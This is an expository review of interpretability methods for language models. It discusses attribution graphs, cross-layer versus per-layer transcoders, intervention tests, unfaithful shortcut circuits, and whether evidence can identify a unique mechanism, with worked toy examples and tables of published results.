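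Ameisen and colleagues set each group of features to the negative of its original value and measured the effects on later groups and on the answer. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate sizes had the opposite effect. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which keeps the original tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Ameisen and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from these specific answers.

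The fall in the "6 + 9" features follows almost automatically from their direct edges, so changes further along the path are better evidence. The survival of the other path is also informative, because a general disruption of the model would probably have damaged both paths. But several design choices made the test easier to pass.

The researchers changed groups of features instead of single ones because many features do similar jobs, so others may compensate for the loss of one. When Chen and colleagues replaced CLT features one at a time, an average of only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect. But changing a group does not show which members produced the effect, so it cannot confirm individual edges. One feature could produce the whole effect even if the network does not use the others. Ameisen and colleagues also formed the groups by hand and preferred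 features whose effects on later nodes had the same sign, so the groups partly depended on the graph.

The strength of the intervention is another concern. Reversing a feature's sign changes the network twice as much as removing the feature. In the acronym circuit, a group with only one feature had a minor effect when set to −1 times its original activation, and the researchers had to use −5 times to see a clear effect. They suspect that their features capture only part of the real mechanisms, and that the rest keeps working after a feature is removed. Strong interventions would also be needed if the graph exaggerated a feature's importance, so the need for them does not favour the researchers' explanation.

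Strong pushes also test the edges outside the range where they apply. Feature activations are never negative on real text, so pushing one below zero may put the network in a state that no prompt produces. In the chain, changing A from 2 to −2 lowers B's input from 4 to −2, which switches B off. The linear edges predict that C will fall from 4 to 0. But B's activation can fall only from 4 to 0, so C falls only to 1, even in the replacement.

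Using the layer with the largest effect also inflates the result, because it takes the best of several attempts. If an irrelevant group had a 10% chance of appearing to matter at each layer, independently of the others, it would have a 65% chance of appearing to matter in at least one of ten layers. A real circuit may also have a best layer, because the length of the patched range affects what the intervention can show. Researchers could separate these explanations by fixing the layer in advance or by running the same search on random features. In the acronym study, the researchers chose the layer by its effect on the logit, so the pattern of effects on other groups is less vulnerable to this bias.

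Comparisons with other features help show whether an intervention succeeded because it targeted the features identified in the graph. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, amplifying the planned-word features improved the models' choice of article, whereas amplifying random active features did not. *DifFRACT* includes a more demanding comparison. FLUX.1[schnell] tends to draw a stop sign in red even when prompted for a white one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red along with three others, setting each to −80 times its activation, on eight prompts with similar colour problems.

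The requested colour appeared in 82.1% of images when the three extra features came from the attribution graph, and in 76.7% when the researchers instead chose features that tended to be active at the same time as the red feature. This difference was not statistically significant. The graph's features destroyed the object in fewer images, 13.8% compared with 21.7%. The graph had a larger advantage in the two other generators, where an AI model judged the images. For FLUX.1[dev], the requested colour appeared in 82% of the originally red images with the graph's features and 63% with the other features. For SD3.5-medium, the figures were 66% and 41%. Most of the success was possible without the graph's edges, so only the advantage over the other features is evidence for them.

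### What frozen attention leaves out

If attention is frozen, an attribution graph omits a feature's effects on where the network attends, and an intervention with attention also frozen can't reveal the omission. In the acronym graph, for instance, the word "National" has little influence on "DAG", and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention patterns.

The omission is most serious when a behaviour depends mainly on attention, as in induction, where a model continues a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. The "Aunt Sally" graph, for example, doesn't show how Haiku used the word "Aunt" to find the earlier "Sally" that followed it. Suppressing the "Sally" features could confirm the edge from the name to the prediction, but it would not test how Haiku found the name.

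The same problem affects multiple-choice questions. Haiku correctly chooses option B, 1945, as the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options, but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found that this limitation made their graphs essentially useless in many cases.

A later method from Anthropic explains attention in terms of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the attention head, one of several units in an attention layer that each have their own pattern. A head computes a score for each pair of positions,

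$$s = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k ,$$

where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position that is attending, $x_k$ is the stream at the position it may attend to, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. If features with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $v_i$ and $v_j$ describe the two streams, then, apart from bias and error terms,

$$s \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j .$$

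Each term in a head's attention score is the contribution of one pair of features. For "Aunt Sally", the heads that copied the name responded to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name at the token "Sally", but only from the calculation of these heads' scores. Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This intervention tests an explanation of attention, which the earlier graphs did not include.

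The researchers had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that unfrozen heads compensate by attending to positions they would otherwise have ignored. Freezing attention would prevent this compensation, so it can make a path seem more important than it is when the network runs normally.

When attention is explained in this way, the number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders. Effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and the edges may be highly specific to one prompt. The method explains attention scores but not the final attention patterns, which depend on each score relative to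 the scores at other positions.

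## Replacements that reach the right values by another route

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can reconstruct a network's activations perfectly through a path that the network lacks, because the CLT's features can skip layers. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Georg Lange and colleagues show this in a network with a known circuit, and argue that the way researchers train CLTs encourages them to learn such paths.

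### A two-step circuit and a one-step replacement

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they know the correct circuit. The first MLP has four neurons and the second has one:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

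$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

Neuron $e$ is 1 when $a$ is true and $b$ is false, and $f$ is 1 in the reverse case, so one of them is active exactly when $a$ XOR $b$ is true. Neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The answer $i$ is 1 only when each pair has an active neuron. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. Both reconstructed every MLP output perfectly. The PLTs kept the two steps, and their second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer features and computed all the outputs with eight first-layer features that act as a lookup table. Four of them correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and write the intermediate values and the final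 answer together. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding values.

A graph built from this CLT connects the inputs directly to $i$, with no edge from the intermediate values, although in the network $i$ depends only on those values. The hand-made replacement R4 had the same fault, but here ordinary training produced it.

### Whether the route matters if the answers are right

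One reader suggested testing both replacements on inputs other than +1 and −1, arguing that a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers agreed that the test would be interesting but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. One model might multiply by repeated addition and another by long multiplication, and both would give the same answer for every pair of numbers.

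A simplified lookup table shows how much such a test depends on the inputs chosen. The following formula computes the answer in one step, with one term for each of the four true cases:

$$i = \sum_{s=\pm 1}\;\sum_{t=\pm 1} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big).$$

The formula agrees with the network on the 16 inputs and on every combination of values between −1 and 1, but it can fail outside that range. If a is 1.5, b is −1.5, and c and d are both 1, the network computes $e = 2$ and $i = 1$, but the formula gives 0. A test would therefore need values beyond −1 and 1 to find the shortcut. The CLT the researchers trained has more features than this formula and might diverge from the network on other inputs.

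Another reader argued that a single layer is enough for this task, so a one-layer CLT could count as faithful. The researchers answered that such a CLT can reconstruct everything correctly, but a CLT is meant to show how the network solved the problem, and the network used two steps. The two sides want different levels of agreement between the CLT and the network. Counterfactual agreement is enough for predicting outputs, but not for telling whether a model works through a mathematics problem or recalls a memorised answer, which is one of the uses Lange and colleagues have in mind.

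They also acknowledge that their example is tiny and that a lookup table may be impractical for larger problems. For an AND of ten XORs, the two-step design needs 21 neurons, but a table needs 1,024 entries for the true cases alone. If a network must handle many such combinations, a CLT may have to represent the intermediate step. However, the sparsity penalty does not prevent large tables, because it applies to the features active on each token, not to the size of the dictionary.

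### What an extra decoder costs

The argument that training favours shortcuts rests on the CLT's sparsity penalty. An active feature $j$ adds $\lambda \tanh(c\,\lVert W_j\rVert\,a_j)$, where $\lVert W_j\rVert$ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. If the feature writes to $N$ layers with a vector of length $w$ for each, the joined length is

$$\sqrt{w^2 + w^2 + \cdots + w^2} = \sqrt{N}\,w .$$

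If $N$ separate features each write to one layer, their lengths add up to $Nw$. For $N = 4$, the total is $4w$, compared with $2w$ for the single feature. The tanh widens this gap because it levels off at 1 for each feature. The table gives the penalty when $c \times w \times a = 1$.

| Arrangement | Decoder length | Penalty, in units of $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| One feature writing to one layer | $w$ | 0.76 |
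| One feature writing to four layers | $2w$ | 0.96 |
| One feature writing to four layers, with the lengths summed | $4w$ | 1.00 |
| Four features writing to one layer each | $w$ each | 3.05 |

Three extra decoders on an active feature therefore add about $0.2\lambda$ to the penalty, while three extra active features add about $2.3\lambda$. Training methods that fix the number of active features instead of penalising them add no penalty for extra decoders. The method of Zhuo and colleagues even favours features with extra decoders, because it selects features by their activation multiplied by the length of their decoders joined into one vector.

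Lange and colleagues consider summing the decoder lengths the most promising remedy, since a feature that writes to $N$ layers would then incur the same penalty as $N$ separate features. The penalties match only where the tanh is nearly linear. In the table's third row, the tanh cancels almost all of the extra penalty. That may be why one researcher who tried the remedy on CLTs for Qwen 3 informally reported little change in how active features were spread across layers. Applying a separate tanh to each layer's decoder would bring the penalty to 3.05, the same as for four features.

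Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer network, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400 and prevent the longest jumps, although a feature could still skip steps within its five layers. Lange and colleagues had not tested these remedies.

The toy network is stronger evidence that the CLT can take a shortcut than that sparsity gives it an incentive to. On the four true inputs, the network has three active neurons and the CLT has only one active feature. But on the other twelve, the network has at most one active neuron and the CLT has two or three active features. Averaged over all inputs, the network has 1.25 active neurons and the CLT has about two active features, so the shortcut is not sparser by a simple count. Part of the reason may be that the researchers standardised the data, which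 turned outputs of zero into nonzero values that the CLT had to produce.

### Early layers in language models

If training favours reusing early features, CLTs should have more active features in early layers than PLTs do. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens of training text. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. PLTs trained jointly with an otherwise matching setup had similar numbers in every layer, so the activations alone do not explain the imbalance.

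The pattern is less simple in a larger model. Zhuo and colleagues used a CLT for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base whose 360 active features could be distributed freely among its layers. Layer 16 received the most, with 14.4, and the last layer received 0.9. Over layers 5 to 27, the number of features closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct (a correlation of 0.85), but this did not hold at the ends of the network. Layer 3 received 13.8 features despite being easy to reconstruct, while the last layers received few even though most were not especially easy. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to early features that write to all later layers and so help reconstruct the late ones. In this model, the advantage of placing features early competes with the need for features in the middle layers, which are harder to reconstruct. A CLT could therefore take shortcuts even if its first layer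 does not have the most active features.

Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs from PLTs and a CLT for Gemma 2 2B. They added up the positive edges from each layer's features and calculated what share of the contribution to the top logit came from the layers up to a given depth. The share rose steadily through the network with PLTs, whereas nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with the CLT. The prompts were memorised passages, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet. The paper gives their number as 60 in the text but 45 in a figure caption.

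This comparison is less controlled than the one for GPT-2, because different groups trained the CLT and the PLTs. A CLT edge also combines everything the source feature writes on the way to its target. If a concept appears in the first layer and stays useful throughout the network, a CLT will correctly assign much of the influence to that layer. Concentration in early layers could therefore reflect legitimate merging, skipped steps, or both.

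Shabalin and Piotrowski provide a different kind of indirect evidence. For every feature in two open CLTs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B, they measured the share of its squared decoder length that goes to later layers:

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell' > \ell} \lVert W_{dec}^{\ell \to \ell'} \rVert^2}{\sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} \lVert W_{dec}^{\ell \to \ell'} \rVert^2}.$$

A feature that writes equally to its own layer and the next four scores 0.8. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its encoder resembled that of any single MLP neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. Features unlike any neuron generally scored above 0.8, while a distinct group of neuron-like features in late layers scored around 0.5.

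Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neuron-like features accounted for most of the agreement with the MLP's gradients in the PLTs they studied. They suggest that cross-layer connections may therefore be unfaithful, but they call the result preliminary and did not measure gradient agreement for the CLTs. A neuron writes only to its own layer's output, so a feature that correctly merged the work of several layers would also be likely to write to later layers and resemble any one neuron less.

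### Two accounts of a memorised licence

Lange and colleagues found a case where the two kinds of transcoder lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. The MIT licence, a standard text that accompanies free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B has memorised the passage and predicts "sell" after "and/or".

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce the answer. One group promotes forms of the word "sell" and depends on features for the "and/or" construction and for software licences. The other promotes present-tense verbs in general and receives input from the other verbs in the list. Some direct connections from the licence's words may reflect memorisation. The researchers interpret this as general grammar with a small memorised correction.

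The CLT graph also has features for saying "sell", but they connect mainly to features in the first two layers that respond to particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. The researchers could not find a counterpart to the present-tense group. This graph suggests a memorised lookup that makes little use of grammar.

Further tests support the existence of the present-tense features. They activated at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Multiplying them by −0.7 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and the same intervention on an invented licence shifted predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing". Features that served only to recall the MIT licence would not behave this way, so a CLT that merges the present-tense features into a memorisation feature leaves out a mechanism that also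 applies to other text.

These tests show that Gemma's output responds to the directions the features write, but not that Gemma computes those directions from the inputs in the PLT graph. Lange and colleagues concede that Gemma might use a shallow lookup, as the CLT describes, in which case the intermediate structure would be an artifact of the PLT. One reader also pointed out that the CLT might have missed a feature in this case. The researchers replied that their theory predicts such omissions, but one example cannot show how common they are. They also mention an unexplained finding that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, which should be the easiest for a lookup table.

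### What CLTs gain by skipping layers

CLTs skip layers to avoid the repetition that Ameisen and colleagues found in PLT graphs, where many similar features activate one another in sequence, each strengthening the same signal. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaces them with features in layer 1.

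To measure the effect on whole graphs, they calculated how much influence travels along paths with each number of edges. If a two-edge path carries an influence of 0.2 and a three-edge path carries 0.4, for example, the average length is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.2 + 3 \times 0.4}{0.2 + 0.4} \approx 2.7 .$$

For an analogy about capital cities, this calculation gave average path lengths of 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. Shorter paths are easier to read, probably raise the replacement score, and make it less likely that one missing feature will break a chain and hide everything before it. CLTs take more compute per feature but need fewer features. At equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found them as good as PLTs or better, depending on the measure.

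In the PLT graph for the same example, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce one another through several layers. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here if the interaction also occurs in the original network. They identified this problem a year before the toy model demonstrated it.

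Merging seven Copenhagen features loses little, because each repeats what the previous one represented. The step from Copenhagen to Denmark adds a fact about the world, and an explanation that omits it misses what the prompt was meant to reveal. The CLT's training objective treats both cases the same way, because it rewards any early feature that can predict the later outputs.

### Blocking the handoff between layers

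To tell the cases apart, Lange and colleagues first suggest comparing the directions in which the layers write. If an earlier layer's output is largely perpendicular to the later layer's, the earlier layer is probably producing a separate intermediate result rather than adding part of the same feature early.

They then propose a causal test that blocks the later layer from reading what the earlier one wrote. The behaviour should survive if several layers contribute independently to one feature, as though they were parts of a single wide MLP, and fail if the later layer transforms an intermediate result.

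In the Boolean network, when $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i$ is 1. If a researcher prevents the second MLP from reading $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 - 1) = 0$. The CLT still gives 1 because it has no connection from those values to $i$. The two disagree in this way on all four inputs for which $i$ is normally 1. They agree on the other twelve, where $i$ is 0 whether or not the second MLP reads those values.

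Blocking the handoff is a test of where the second layer's neuron gets its information. Removing the neuron would be a less specific test. It would show that the neuron contributes to the answer, but a neuron that worked directly from the original inputs would contribute too.

The experiment is easy in the toy network because every value has its own direction. In a language model, a researcher would have to estimate which part of the residual stream carries the intermediate result, then remove it only from the input to the later MLP. This could remove too much and damage unrelated computations, or remove too little and leave part of the result in the MLP's input.

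Chains of amplification are also hard to classify with this test. In the Copenhagen example, each feature helps to activate the next, so blocking one connection could weaken all the later features even though they represent the same thing. The classification would then depend on how much the later features weakened and whether the signal could still reach the later layer from the original token.

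Lange and colleagues have run the test only in the toy network, and it would be useful to try it on the licence example. In the PLT graph, features for the "and/or" construction and for software licences activate the later features for "sell". If the PLT graph is right, blocking that connection in Gemma should substantially weaken the "sell" features. If the "sell" features depend almost entirely on the first two layers, as in the CLT graph, they should change very little.

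## Whether the evidence can single out one mechanism

The two graphs for the MIT licence give different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". Blocking one connection inside the network might show which is right, but only if the two explanations imply different results for that test. Researchers can read every weight in the network, so they know the mechanism exactly at that level. The simpler descriptions are uncertain because several may fit the same network. Whether a replacement uses "the same mechanism" then depends on which differences count.

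### Two pathways to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard statistics found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. Many interpretability methods similarly find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. The paper traces part of the problem to redundancy, and illustrates it with a network that has one input, two internal nodes and one output:

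$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B.$$

The input $X$ is 0 or 1, both nodes copy it, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either node is 1, so $Y$ equals $X$. An explanation lists the nodes that matter and treats the others as always 0, so it predicts that setting an unlisted node has no effect. The table compares each explanation's prediction for $Y$ with the network's output.

| Nodes in the explanation | No intervention | $A$ set to 0 | $A$ set to 1 | $B$ set to 0 | $B$ set to 1 |
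|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | wrong if $X=1$ | wrong if $X=1$ | always wrong | wrong if $X=1$ | always wrong |
| $A$ | right | wrong if $X=1$ | right | right | wrong if $X=0$ |
| $B$ | right | right | wrong if $X=0$ | wrong if $X=1$ | right |
| $A$ and $B$ | right | right | right | right | right |

Without an intervention, three explanations fit the observations of $X$ and $Y$ perfectly: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both nodes together. More observations would not distinguish them. Choosing the smallest explanation rules out the correct one, which uses both nodes, and leaves $A$ alone and $B$ alone tied at one node each. Any rule that treats the two nodes alike must score them equally, because swapping their names leaves the network unchanged.

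Setting $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 rules out the explanation with only $B$, which predicts 0 when the network outputs 1. Setting $A$ to 0 while $X$ is 1 then rules out the explanation with only $A$, because the network still outputs 1 through $B$.

Setting either $A$ or $B$ to 0 on its own never changes $Y$, so a researcher who removes one node at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Chen and colleagues similarly found that setting a single feature to zero in a CLT often had no effect.

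It is obvious which interventions to try in this network, but redundant pathways in a language model may operate only in some contexts. Finding interventions that separate them is an open problem.

### Faithful relative to a set of tests

The general framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* requires three choices: the questions an explanation must answer, the explanations allowed, and a measure of error. The average error of an explanation $e$ is

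$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[\, D(q(M),\, S_e(q)) \,\big].$$

Here $q$ is a question such as "what is $Y$ if $A$ is set to 1?", $q(M)$ is the network's answer, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, $D$ measures how far apart they are, and $\mu$ sets how often each question comes up. The formula resembles Geiger and colleagues' average disagreement, but the framework also makes the set of allowed explanations explicit. The mechanism is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. If some explanations answer every question perfectly, adding questions can rule some of them out but cannot bring others into the group.

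One way to test a transcoder is to measure its reconstruction error on ordinary text. If two quantities are perfectly correlated in that text, a transcoder that reads the wrong one can still have zero error and pass. A claim that a replacement model is faithful is therefore relative to the inputs and interventions used to test it. When several explanations fit the evidence, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

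The remedy depends on why several explanations fit. If the allowed explanations are so flexible that many fit the limited data, restricting them helps. If the network has redundant pathways, as in the example, restricting the explanations may only force an arbitrary choice, and researchers need more interventions.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of a network pass common tests, using a network small enough to search. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR.

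They ran every possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections deleted, and 85 gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. An interpretation passed if the neuron's activations fell into separate ranges for 0 and 1 that matched the gate's output. The 85 subnetworks had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

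They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent the algorithms' intermediate values. They found 159 ways to place the algorithms in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for subnetworks with interpretations, and from 8 to 3,700 for placements of algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts, but only up to about four gates. Preferring sparser explanations did not narrow them to one.

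These counts depend on the tests. A subnetwork only had to give the right final answer, and deleting neurons usually changes the activations of later ones, so many of the 85 subnetworks would probably fail the layer-by-layer comparison that a transcoder has to pass. The counts therefore don't estimate how many different transcoders could fit an MLP. They do show that neither perfect outputs nor perfect interchange accuracy guarantees a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from their networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

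### When any algorithm fits any network

To run an interchange intervention, a researcher has to decide where in the network an algorithm's variable is located. Researchers usually choose a set of directions in a layer's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if they can use any invertible function to locate the variable. The researcher applies the function to the activations, swaps some of the resulting numbers for those from another input, and reverses the function.

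With no limit on the function's complexity, they proved, any algorithm for a task can fit any network that solves the task, with perfect interchange accuracy. The proof has four other assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

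The second and third assumptions roughly explain why the theorem is true. Because each input produces distinct activations, a complex enough function can identify the input from them. It can then map that input to an activation that makes the later layers produce whatever output the algorithm requires.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with random weights on indirect object identification, and interchange accuracy reached 100% with a flexible function. A random network has no mechanism for choosing the right name, so the function must have supplied it. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so testing on new cases can expose this kind of fit.

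Allowing only linear functions also helps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear functions came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's ability did. But this restriction assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks do not. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

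The theorem does not make every attribution graph trivially faithful, because a transcoder feature reads one direction and writes along fixed ones, leaving no flexible function in which an algorithm could be hidden. This approach requires the same assumption about linear encoding. A transcoder with hundreds of thousands of features is also flexible in its own way, as the lookup tables for addition illustrate.

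Interventions can still separate good explanations from bad ones if they cover enough of the system. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) took ten systems with accepted explanations and altered either the system or the explanation to make the explanation invalid. Of more than thirty measures, only causal ones reliably distinguished valid from invalid explanations, and only when they included interventions on variables that the explanation left out. In the two-pathway network, setting $B$ to 1 is such an intervention for the explanation that lists only $A$. The researchers matched each explanation to its system by hand, so the experiment tests whether a measure can be used to recognise a good explanation, which is easier than finding one.

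Case studies of attribution graphs mostly alter features inside the graph. A comparable check would alter features that pruning removed, to see whether the output stays almost the same.

Another approach is to compare two networks without explaining either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) introduces an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation, and demonstrates it on toy models and pretrained language models. It would be natural to try the algorithm on a network and its replacement.

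### Retraining with a different random seed

Training the same transcoder twice is a simple way to look for ambiguity. The table gives Shabalin and Piotrowski's results for transcoders of five sizes at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with each size trained from two random seeds. They counted a feature as shared if some feature in the other run had an encoder and a decoder that each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. Each transcoder had 64 active features per token. The percentages in the third and fourth columns are calculated from their counts.

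| Features in the transcoder | Shared features | Share of all features | Shared features that copy a neuron | Share of activations from shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 78% | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 74% | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 67% | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% | 13.7% |

The number of shared features only slightly more than doubled when the transcoder was made about 32 times as large. Between 89% and 94% of the features that copy a neuron recurred at every size. Among the other features, the proportion that recurred fell from about 9% in the smallest transcoder to 1% in the largest.

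Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that the number of features, 22,000, is close to the layer's neuron count, which is 20,480 if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because fewer than half of the features copy a neuron.

The results also depend on how the transcoder is trained. With JumpReLU activations and different training code, 67,000 of a transcoder's 262,000 features were shared, and at most 13,000 of those copied neurons. So features can be stable without copying neurons. This exception matters because Anthropic's CLTs and Google's transcoders for Gemma 3 also use JumpReLU.

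The difference may be due less to the activation function than to other details of training, such as the size of the initial weights. Many features in the second set of transcoders were never active on a test sample. Of the rest, about a third recurred, whether the transcoders used JumpReLU (67,000 of 202,000) or a fixed number of active features (28,000 of 83,000). The figure was about 8% for the transcoder of the same size trained with the first code.

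### What a missing match means

A feature that appears in only one run is not necessarily wrong, but its form depends partly on the random seed, so its label does not describe the network alone. Caution is warranted partly because the encoders of features that do not copy neurons can stay close to their random starting directions. In one transcoder, the median cosine similarity between these encoders and their starting directions was 0.48, and the values were spread almost evenly over the whole range.

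These leftovers can prevent a match on their own. Suppose two runs learn exactly the same new component for a feature, but each encoder keeps a cosine of $c$ with its own starting direction. Random directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the two encoders is about

$$1 - c^2 .$$

At $c = 0.48$ this is 0.77, just enough for a match, but it falls below 0.7 once $c$ exceeds about 0.55. Given the even spread, roughly four in ten of these features would fail the test even if they had learned all the same things.

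Two runs can also divide the same quantity into features at different points. Suppose a layer represents compass direction as a circle, and each run covers the circle with three features 120 degrees apart. If one set is rotated 60 degrees from the other, the closest pairs have a cosine of 0.5 and none match, although both runs describe the same circle. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate nearly matching features or whether they form continuous families.

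A match between the transcoders from two training runs does not establish that they are faithful. Both runs use the same data and training objective, so the transcoders may make the same mistake. For example, if the data repeat one point many times, both transcoders might memorise it even though the original network does not.

A better test of the unshared features would apply the same perturbations to both transcoders and compare their responses with each other and with the MLP's. If all three responses match, the transcoders have only divided the computation differently. If the transcoders' responses differ, at least one has the wrong mechanism.

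### Does a hidden difference matter?

Two mechanisms might give the same output for every possible input, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. Lange and colleagues used this example to answer readers who care about unfaithfulness only when it leads to wrong predictions.

The two methods do differ under intervention. If someone changes the multiplication table so that 2 × 4 gives 9, long multiplication of 12 by 34 gives 409 instead of 408. Repeated addition doesn't use the table, so it still gives 408. The disagreement is therefore about whether the test set should include changes to internal values as well as new inputs.

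People who use a network give it inputs and do not clamp its neurons, so a replacement that predicted the output for every input would cover most of what they want to know. Anyone who wants to edit the network needs an account that also predicts the effects of internal changes. In the two-pathway network, the explanation that lists only $A$ predicts the output perfectly for both inputs, but removing $A$ would not stop the network from outputting 1.

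An account can also leave out internal steps and still be correct. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) notes that even a table of inputs and outputs is a causal abstraction of a network, so it describes the network correctly, though very coarsely. A table of inputs and final answers for Lange and colleagues' Boolean network would be correct in this sense. Their CLT also reproduces the intermediate values, but it wrongly implies that changing them would not affect the answer.

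*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours judging explanations by their usefulness for a stated purpose, but the argument does not depend on that view. Someone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm still needs evidence that rules out the alternatives, and such evidence may not always exist. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

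Olah suggests that faithfulness is probably a matter of degree. Any score for it depends on the tests and their weights. If $X$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the five columns of the two-pathway table count equally, the explanation with only $A$ and the one with only $B$ are each wrong 20% of the time. If the tests include only three of those columns (no intervention, $A$ set to 1, and $B$ set to 0), the explanation with $A$ is never wrong and the one with $B$ is wrong a third of the time.

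Faithfulness and simplicity, which Olah treats as separate concerns, can conflict. Both one-node explanations of the two-pathway network are simpler than the correct one, and a sparsity penalty favours simplicity. An explanation can also be neither simple nor faithful. A lookup table for addition is clumsy, and it is unfaithful too if it responds differently from the network to values between its entries.
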